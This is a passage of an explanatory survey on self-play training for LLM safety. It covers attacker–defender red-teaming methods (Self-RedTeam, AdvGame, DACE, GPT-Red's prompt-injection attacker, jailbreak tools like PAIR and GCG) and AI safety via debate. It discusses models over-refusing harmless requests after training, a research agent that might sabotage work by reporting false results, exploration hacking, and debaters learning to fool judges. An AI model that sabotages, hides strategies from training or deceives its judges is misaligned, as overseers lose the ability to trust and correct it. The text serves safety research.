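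4. The players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent that prompt would give the defender a reward of −1, the lowest possible. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is also −1. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, which contradicts the fourth premise, so no prompt draws an unsafe answer at equilibrium.

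The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models choose their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same argument shows only that the average reward on every prompt is at least 0. For example, suppose the attacker already keeps the defender's average reward at 0 and never sends a certain prompt. If the defender would answer that prompt harmfully 40% of the time, for a reward of −1, and perfectly the other 60%, for a reward of 1, its average reward on the prompt would be 0.2. The attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, so the players can be at equilibrium even though the defender is often unsafe on it. The guarantee still holds in full for requests on which no safe answer earns more than a refusal, because any chance of a harmful answer then brings the average below 0.

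The theorem concerns the third sense of progress because it covers every possible attacker. It defines safety by the judge's verdict. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

Their experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, a 14B version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded.

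| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, a fixed set of disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| PAIR, where a model revises its attack after each failure | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN, which optimises the wording of an attack | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming, where models plan an attack over several messages | 76% | 66% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 96.3% |

PAIR's attacks are single messages, so they would never succeed against a defender at the theorem's equilibrium, except where judges disagree. PAIR did sometimes succeed against the trained model, and the best possible attacker would succeed at least as often, so the model was still some way from equilibrium.

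Training against a learning attacker helped the defender. When the same model was trained only on fixed attacks, with the same extra training on ordinary conversation, it still failed on 50.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

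### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the theorem's guarantee also covers a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests for which no response earns more than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 and cannot do better on those requests. The attacker cannot do better either, because this defender earns 0 on every prompt, so the two are at a Nash equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, would also be at equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn the same reward, so the game gives the useless one no incentive to improve.

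The criticism applies to the simplified game more than to Self-RedTeam's actual training. With the rewards in the first table, an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would switch to harmless requests, because refusing those earns the defender 0 instead of 2. The defender would then gain by answering them, so always refusing is not an equilibrium as long as the judge can recognise a harmless request.

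In an appendix, Liu and colleagues try to connect the theorem to their training rewards. They treat the extra rewards as limits on what each player may do and conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. One of these limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But in their proof, the defender falls back on refusing everything, which this rule forbids. The proof would need a different fallback, such as refusing only harmful requests and answering the rest safely.

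Defenders sometimes learn to refuse too much. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 without letting it reason privately before answering, the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 53%. With private reasoning, the share was 94%.

In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, who include both critics of Self-RedTeam and two of its authors, study attacks that spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages. They prove that refusing everything is optimal whenever the game between attacker and defender scores only safety. They propose first requiring zero harmful outcomes, then choosing the defender that is most helpful in the worst case. They also prove that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent messages cannot, in general, be both perfectly safe and helpful, because the message that reveals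 the aim may have come earlier.

In their experiments, self-play cut the success rate of such attacks on a 35B Qwen model from 17% to 7.7% on held-out requests like those used in training. But on WildJailbreak, the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1.4% to 6.7%, and the share a Gemma model refused rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from refusing more often in general.

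### One network in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues also criticise Self-RedTeam's use of a single network. Let $g_D$ be the direction in which changing the network's weights most improves its defence, and $g_A$ the direction that most improves its attack-writing. A training step for the defender moves the weights by $\eta g_D$, where $\eta$ is a small number. Its side effect on the quality of the attacks is roughly

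$$\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_D)$$

In a shared network with two weights, where $g_D = (1, 0)$, $g_A = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the side effect is −0.05, so a training step for the defender makes the attacker worse. If each role has its own weights, $g_D$ is zero for all the attacker's weights and $g_A$ is zero for all the defender's. Their dot product is always 0, and the defender's training affects the attacker only by giving it a harder opponent.

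La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles pull a shared network in conflicting directions until it settles on a compromise. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. The network then stops writing attacks it can already handle, without necessarily finding stronger ones, and the pressure on the defender fades. The formula alone doesn't prove this, because the product can be positive, negative or close to 0. An attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether sharing weights does much harm.

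Their remedy is to freeze the original network and train two small sets of additional weights (LoRA adapters), one for each role. This adds only about 1–3% to each model's weights. *MAGIC* (2026) uses more resources to separate the roles. It trains two models in turn, keeping one frozen while the other trains.

La Malfa and colleagues then had each method's attackers try 100 harmful requests on the original model and on the other method's defender.

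| Attacker | Target | Success, 3B | Success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The tests on the original model show that separate adapters produced stronger attackers. The last two rows can't be used to compare the defenders, because the attacker changes along with the target. That would require testing both defenders against the same attacker.

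The stronger attackers did not always produce safer defenders. On WildJailbreak, the 3B model with separate adapters failed on 72% of requests and the Self-RedTeam model on 89%. At 14B, the model with separate adapters did worse, failing on 71% compared with 66% for Self-RedTeam. Adapter training was also sometimes unstable, and in a typical failure the model produced only exclamation marks.

Published failure rates depend heavily on how each team runs the test, so comparing them within a paper is safer than comparing them between papers. For the 7B Self-RedTeam model on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report 49%, La Malfa and colleagues 73%, and a team at Meta 41%.

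### When the attacker's aim is not the defender's loss

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) argues that attack and defence should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is easy to do and teaches the defender little about real attacks.

AdvGame gives the attacker a goal of its own. On a harmful request, it rewards the defender for steering the user towards safe, related information and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. On a harmless request, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect. Gibberish earns the attacker neither reward, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

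AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. The two roles are separate models, and the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one alone. The answers used in training come from a running average of each model's recent weights, much like the averaged networks that reduced exploitability in small games. To find out which changes mattered, Paulus and colleagues removed some of them one at a time. The table gives the success rates of fixed sets of attacks on a 7B Qwen model. (The row labels in their published table are out of step with the numbers, but their main results show which row is the full method.)

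| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame trained on single scores (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full, but the attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full, but the judge scores answers singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full, but without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

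The GRPO version of AdvGame is the most similar to Self-RedTeam, though it uses separate models for the attacker and defender and its rewards are not zero-sum. It did better than Self-RedTeam on all three tests, but only slightly on HarmBench. Judging answers in pairs and averaging the weights made more difference than training the attacker. A defender trained against an attacker that never learned to attack still did far better than Self-RedTeam, so AdvGame's advantage is weak evidence that self-play itself helps.

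Paulus and colleagues also ran attack methods that adapt to the trained models. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of requests against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which searches for character strings that may make no sense to a reader, did about equally well against both, at 25.3% and 23.4%. Testing only with readable attacks like PAIR's would have made AdvGame look much harder to exploit than it was. One Llama model trained with AdvGame also over-refused, answering only 70% of the suspicious-looking but harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 99% before training.

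### Forgetful defenders and narrow attackers

A defender that learns to resist a new attack can lose its resistance to an old one, so the attacker could cycle through the same attacks. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss by replaying old attacks, which directly tests for progress in the second sense. If attacks that worked 10% of the time when they were new now work 25% of the time, the defender has lost 15 percentage points of resistance to them.

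DACE mixes old attacks into the defender's training to prevent forgetting, favouring those that still seem dangerous or have rarely been retested. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also replays a defender's past failures. To keep the attacks varied, DACE sorts them into 120 combinations of topic and style and rewards the attacker for using neglected ones.

Yu and colleagues then tested saved attackers against saved defenders. No attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a defender from a later round, and each side kept improving against any fixed opponent. This is good evidence of progress in the second sense. Attackers from outside the training did much better. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method, succeeded on 43% of requests against a 7B DACE model, and X-Teaming succeeded on 79% when it could try ten plans for each request. DACE had lowered these rates from 75% and 95%, but the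 model was still highly exploitable even though it resisted every attacker from its own training.

A low attack success rate during training can also mean that the attacker has become weak. After 150 training steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against four unfamiliar models 44% of the time on average. After 300 steps, that rate had fallen to 14%, below the 33% achieved by an untrained attacker. Its success rate against MAGIC's own defender also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%, which would have looked like an improvement in the defence without the results from the other models.

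Attacks can become less varied even as they succeed more often. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models together and rewarded the attacker only for success. In all three runs, the variety of attacks written for the same request fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting level, while success against a frozen copy of the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Self-play may therefore slow but not stop the loss of variety that Liu and colleagues saw against a fixed defender. Attacks can also become less convincing. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, while its successful attacks went from an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 for how convincing they were to 2.4.

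### GPT-Red

The largest test of this kind of training so far comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's.

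In each round, a defender chosen from a varied group gets an ordinary agent task, and the attacker gets a goal, such as leaking private data. The attacker can change only one part of what the defender reads. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version, but an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, and the defender can't do well by stopping work.

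In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues studied how the two sides develop when the attacker tries to make a model break instructions from a higher authority. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. They describe this as healthy learning. The curve is evidence of progress only in the first sense, because two players cycling through strategies would produce the same dips and recoveries.

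Their tests across checkpoints are more informative. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attackers made progress in the second sense. The defenders' resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily, and they ended up more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers. This is evidence that the defenders made progress in the fourth sense, to the extent that the held-out attacks resemble real ones.

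When trained against only one defender, the attacker often fell back on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. AlphaStar used its population of opponents mostly to make its main agents robust, while here the population also keeps the attacker versatile.

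OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, and types of task, left out of training | Resisted more than 50% in each test, and up to 89% |
| Attacks imitating the model's own private reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
| GPT-Red writing new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 contest | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
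| Attacks that people wrote for that contest | Resisted all of them |

The tests with held-out attacks and tasks show that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of known attacks, since the held-out tasks included all of agentic coding. These tests and the contest results together are evidence of progress in the fourth sense. But GPT-Red wrote most of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its work. The contest entrants were independent of GPT-Red, but they wrote their attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

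None of these figures establishes progress in the third sense. The result of under 4% comes closest, because GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But that result gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve in those scenarios. A stronger test would be to train a new adversary against GPT-5.6, preferably starting from a different model and using methods that played no part in GPT-5.6's training. In Go, patched versions of KataGo resisted the original adversary but lost to newly trained adversaries.

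Wallace and colleagues' own experiments suggest that an attacker trained against a fixed defender would measure that defender's exploitability better than GPT-Red would. When they trained attackers without letting the defender learn, the attackers became more effective against that defender and less effective against others. This narrowness is a drawback in a general testing tool, but measuring exploitability requires finding the attacks that work best against one particular defender.

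## The argument that self-play can make AI debate trustworthy

Training an attacker against a defender works only as well as the judge that scores them, and some answers are too hard for any available judge to assess. For example, a person who asks an AI system for a research paper or a large computer program may be unable to tell whether the result is sound. For such cases, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about the answer and a person decides which of them won. Both systems are trained to win through self-play. The hope is that the best way to win is to give the right answer and defend it honestly.

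### The debate game

The simplest version has four rules:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to make its own victory more likely.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. But if both debaters choose their strongest points, the one line of argument the judge hears is evidence about all the lines they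 could have taken. In the same way, an amateur can watch one game of Go between professionals and learn something about who is better.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a more exact version of this idea. Suppose Alice claims that there are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. She must also say how many lie below 500, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range a thousand times as long needs only ten more rounds.

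Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class most researchers believe is much smaller.

Nobody can build perfect debaters, so Irving and colleagues proposed using self-play to approximate them. They pointed to its successes in Go, chess and Dota 2. One network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters equally strong. A model that predicts the judge's decisions can score most of the debates to save human time. After training, a user can simply take the system's opening answer.

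The case for trusting that answer rests on four premises:

1. Under these rules and with this judge, honest argument wins at equilibrium.
2. Training brings the debaters close to equilibrium.
3. Debaters close to equilibrium give few wrong answers.
4. Training does not mainly teach the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

"Honest" here means arguing for the correct answer and "lying" means arguing for a wrong one, whatever goes on inside the system.

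### Does honest argument win?

The PSPACE proof depends on Bob knowing which half of Alice's range contains the error. If the numbers in that range are hundreds of digits long, Bob could not realistically find this out.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this weakness had appeared in debates between people. On every physics question they were studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. In their simplest illustration, a number is too large for either debater to factor, but both know from a quick test that it has factors. Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows that one of these is false but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits the claim he picked in the same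 way.

An argument that branches ten ways at each of five levels ends in 100,000 small claims. If only one is false, a debater who chooses at random will almost always lead the judge to a true one. The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, and that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of that kind.

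One response is to have one debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). The other debater names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge looks at that step. An honest debater then needs only a practical amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a whole legal contract by reading a few sentences.

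*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may find an answer by a short route of its own when the argument people could check is too long for it to write out. Debaters would then have to explore a few branches of an unwritten argument, which brings obfuscation back.

The amount the judge has to read is less of an obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debater who writes down the result of every step in a long calculation and an opponent who names a faulty one. For a calculation of about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits of the record, 20 to learn which step is in dispute and three to check it. But the result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with flaws that neither side can find.

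### Letting a debater be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with obfuscation by asking Bob for probabilities instead of requiring him to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his number is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but loses if she gets the direction wrong.

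Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says his number for some part is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she says it is too high, so her obfuscation no longer helps her.

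A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a sound argument, by doubting every part a little and concluding that the whole is probably false. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

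$$P(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low $\rho$ is good. Three cases show how much it varies:

| Argument | $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug (66 of 99 do) | about 4 |
| Most studies support a drug (50 of 99 do) | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of them essential | 100 |

To overturn the majority in the first row, Bob would have to flip 17 of the 66 favourable studies, about a quarter. He therefore can't deny the conclusion without being wrong by about 25 percentage points on at least one study, which gives an honest Alice an error to catch. In the second row, doubting each favourable study by 2% is enough to overturn the majority.

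A correct but unstable argument loses the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this limits the method's usefulness rather than its safety, because the system rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. They suggest that a proof checker such as Lean could handle the mathematical parts of a dispute, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The original theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed it, and the current version dates from July 2026. The theorem also has a practical weakness, because its bound on Bob's size relative to Alice's includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and far too large to be useful for 99 studies at once.

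*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with simpler rules. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he disputes a subclaim picked at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so a random pick exposes her at least a quarter of the time.

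Over $d$ levels of argument, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so Bob would almost certainly catch the lie over several thousand debates. The full tree of claims, with 99 branches at each level, would have about 9.5 billion endpoints.

Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if they use human judgement only to answer individual questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find the flaw. Honest argument can win when the evidence is plentiful and the debaters can break it into parts they understand. But for long chains in which every link matters, Barnes and Christiano's pessimism was largely right, and progress will need some further assumption about how people judge.

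### Do the rules force debaters to cycle?

Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, training still has to reach that equilibrium. Debate as Irving and colleagues first described it is more like Go than poker, because it ends after a fixed number of statements, the debaters take turns, and each sees everything the other has said. Any game like this has an optimal strategy that never randomises, which can be found by working backwards from the last statement. For every possible debate up to that point, the last speaker has a best choice. Those choices determine the best statement before it, and so on back to the opening. This holds even if the judge's verdicts are partly random, because the debaters can work backwards from their chances of winning.

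So nothing in these rules forces learners to chase each other as they do in matching pennies, but small changes to the rules could. Suppose a judge finds argument A more convincing than B, B more convincing than C, and C more convincing than A. If the debaters speak in turn, the second always wins by choosing the right counter. Irving and colleagues suggest that having both debaters speak at once could remove such an advantage, but that would turn this example into rock-paper-scissors, in which the only equilibrium is to choose at random. Their other suggestions, to play each debate twice with the roles swapped or to give one side a head start in points, avoid that problem.

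Private information can have the same effect. Barnes and Christiano let each side question a saved copy of its opponent to stop debaters from later changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later turned to, so it can't tailor its answers. This rule is useful, but it introduces private information into the game.

Players' limited ability can also lead to cycling. Irving and colleagues note that a game with nothing hidden can behave like one with hidden information if the players can't work out everything they see. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, for example, Bob sees Alice's whole argument but can't tell which subclaim is false, so they are playing hide-and-seek. If Bob learns to dispute the kind of subclaim where Alice last hid her error, the next Alice gains by hiding it elsewhere. A learner that always adapts to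 the latest opponent could repeat this cycle indefinitely. But Bob can use the structure of the argument to calculate the right probability of disputing each subclaim, so developers could program this choice instead of leaving it to training.

### How honest debaters could forget to catch lies

Irving and colleagues describe another cycle, which doesn't depend on randomising. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at catching lies and forget how. One then starts lying again and wins for a while.

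A debater could get better and better at ordinary debates without becoming hard to fool, even if honest and vigilant play is optimal. Against an honest opponent, a debater that can catch lies earns the same reward as one that can't, so training does nothing to preserve the skill. KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks probably has a similar cause.

Keeping old opponents in the training pool might help, though Irving and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to. In 2018, they knew of no theory showing that self-play must converge to optimal play. The regularised methods from Stratego and poker have since given better reasons for optimism, but their proofs don't cover large neural networks.

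Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should be easier to train than prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, a good Bob exists for every Alice, but he depends on her whole strategy, so he may have to change whenever she does. The proof that he exists also constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has, so it doesn't show how to train him. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does.

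A dominant strategy removes one reason to cycle, because it remains a best response when the opponent changes. Forgetting can still happen, because other strategies can tie with the dominant one. For example, lying does just as well as honesty against a Bob who never catches anyone. Li and colleagues assert that dominant strategies are much easier to train in practice, but they give a theoretical argument for this.

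### Low regret with an astronomical number of statements

In a zero-sum game, if both players keep their regret low, their average strategies come close to equilibrium. Standard methods for doing this keep a tally for every move, which is impossible when a move can be any sentence. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether a learner can keep regret low without these tallies.

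They assume an "oracle", a procedure that searches all the moves and returns the one that would have done best against the opponent's past play. If the learner follows an exact oracle, earlier work shows that the regret an efficient method can guarantee grows with the square root of the number of moves, $N$. For messages of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of plain text), $\sqrt{N}$ has 151 digits. The picture changes if the oracle adds random noise to each move's score before choosing. Regret per round over $T$ rounds is then, up to a constant factor, at most

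$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

For 1,000-bit messages, $\ln N$ is about 693, so after a million rounds this falls to about 0.026 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Without the noise, the learner would switch predictably to whatever looks best, and an opponent could exploit that.

The theorem shows that a vast number of possible statements doesn't by itself have to make learning hopeless. It falls well short of showing that debate training converges, because it depends almost entirely on the oracle, and nobody has one for debate. Reinforcement learning finds good replies, but in Go it has missed devastating ones. The guarantee also applies to average play rather than to the latest network.

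A debating strategy also involves more than choosing one message, because it must include a reply to everything the opponent might say. There are $2^{1000}$ possible 1,000-bit openings, so there are $2^{1000 \times 2^{1000}}$ possible rules for assigning a 1,000-bit reply to each one. Even the logarithm of that number is astronomical, so the bound is useless if each rule counts as a single move. A practical guarantee would have to rely on some structure that lets a network handle many openings the same way.

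Chen and colleagues tested the idea of adding noise on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both the debaters and the judge. Making the debaters' choices more random and blurring the scores they saw led to more correct verdicts than in ordinary debates (p = 0.045 for the best of three versions). The debaters weren't trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether self-play converges.

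### What a safety case asks of training

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that training had succeeded in a particular system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

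The claim about training has three parts. Debaters of a realistic size must be able to play close to equilibrium. Training must have settled down. It must also have settled close to an equilibrium of the whole game, rather than at a point where neither debater can gain from small changes but one could gain from a very different strategy.

For the second part, they propose checking that further training brings little improvement and that the debaters' answers look reasonable. Developers should measure that improvement against old checkpoints and newly trained opponents, because win rates against the current partner can be misleading.

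The third part worries them most. They note that fast methods exist for solving games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not such a game. They also fear exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, both debaters might never use a type of counterargument that would expose a lie. Their play would then look stable, with no cycle to notice.

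One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the original training did not miss a better reply to her. The same kind of test exposed weaknesses in KataGo. The test is weaker if Bob is a copy of Alice and avoids the same strategies, so training Bob from a different starting model would help.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration, and that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They are optimistic about the research, partly because whether a model has passed up reward it could have earned is a clearer question than whether it is scheming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* objects to this style of safety case. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers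 tend to use them to justify a system after they have built it.

### Is close to equilibrium close enough?

Real debaters will only ever be near equilibrium, and how much this matters depends on how much a lie costs. Suppose that against a competent opponent, each wrong answer earns Alice at least $\Delta$ less than the right one would. If she gives wrong answers to a fraction $f$ of questions, she could gain at least $f\Delta$ on average by becoming honest. If training has left her no more than $\alpha$ to gain, then

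$$f \le \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, at most 2% of her answers are wrong, but if $\Delta$ is only 0.001, there is no such guarantee for the same $\alpha$.

In recursive debate, $\Delta$ can be tiny because most debates never reach the flaw. The theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees that more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of answers are correct if the debaters are within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of equilibrium. For 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$ and five levels, they must be within 0.0000025 of equilibrium, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The best learner in the small takeover auction described earlier reached an exploitability of 0.0007, though in different units. It is hard to imagine anyone training large language models to the precision the theorem requires, let alone confirming that they had.

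This condition is only sufficient, so debaters that don't meet it may still be accurate. Developers can also increase the reward a debater loses by lying if they base each reward on many debates about the same question. Under Li and colleagues' rules, enough repetitions expose a lie almost every time, which brings $\Delta$ close to its maximum. This takes thousands of debates per question, or far more if the argument is deep or sensitive.

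Mistakes can also build up within a single debate. If an honest debater picks the right point to contest 99% of the time, it gets through five rounds without a mistake 95% of the time, 20 rounds 82% of the time and 100 rounds only 37% of the time. In the prime-counting debate, one wrong choice loses Bob the debate, because it leaves him disputing a true claim. A skill that looks reliable in short debates may therefore not be enough in long ones. Liars make mistakes too, so these figures don't predict who wins.

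Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge, though they called this far from a solid argument. Debaters can also be close to equilibrium on average and still fail completely on rare questions. If one question in 1,000 is on a topic where the liar always wins, becoming honest there would change the average payoff by at most 0.002. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate allows such failures because it is an average over questions. The newer protocol guarantees that honest play wins on every question, but a trained network may not play honestly on all of them.

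Buhl and colleagues respond by limiting the harm a wrong answer can do. In their plan, the agent works in a closed data centre that developers reset after each task, and its final paper must survive repeated debates. Training continues during use so that the error rate doesn't rise. They argue that effective sabotage would take several bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to take enough of them in one task. The argument doesn't apply where a single mistake could be disastrous.

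### When the judge is wrong

All these results assume that the judge rules correctly on the final claim. The judge's verdict decides who wins, so if a judge reliably accepts a certain kind of false statement, the optimal strategy is to make such statements, and better training produces more wrong answers. Random mistakes do less harm because they favour neither side and average out over many debates.

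Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small network as the judge. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. In each debate, two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong digit named in advance. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen six. The honest side won 88.9% of the debates and lost the rest. The debaters chose their pixels by tree search rather than learning to debate, so the experiment tested strong play with a weak judge, not self-play training.

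Strong play removed most of the judge's errors. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered, but the lies that still succeeded under strong play were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space that proved a 5 was not an 8.

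Human judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater could steer the discussion towards such a belief. Defenders of debate answer that the opponent has an incentive to point this out, and that developers can train judges, use several at once or avoid questions on which people judge badly. Whether this is enough depends on whether the opponent's warning influences judges more than the manipulation does.

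Buhl and colleagues add that most training rewards would come from a model imitating human judges, so debaters could also learn to exploit differences between the model's judgements and those of people. In recursive debate, a liar might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last claim would not notice. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Proofs about equilibria can't show how often real judges make mistakes that debaters can learn to exploit, so testing the premise that human judgement is good enough requires experiments with trained debaters.

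## What happened when debaters were trained

For several years after Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, most experiments used human debaters or language models that were prompted rather than trained to argue. In 2023, an early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Later attempts have done better, but they have also shown that debaters readily learn to win by fooling the judge.

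### A small gain on reading questions

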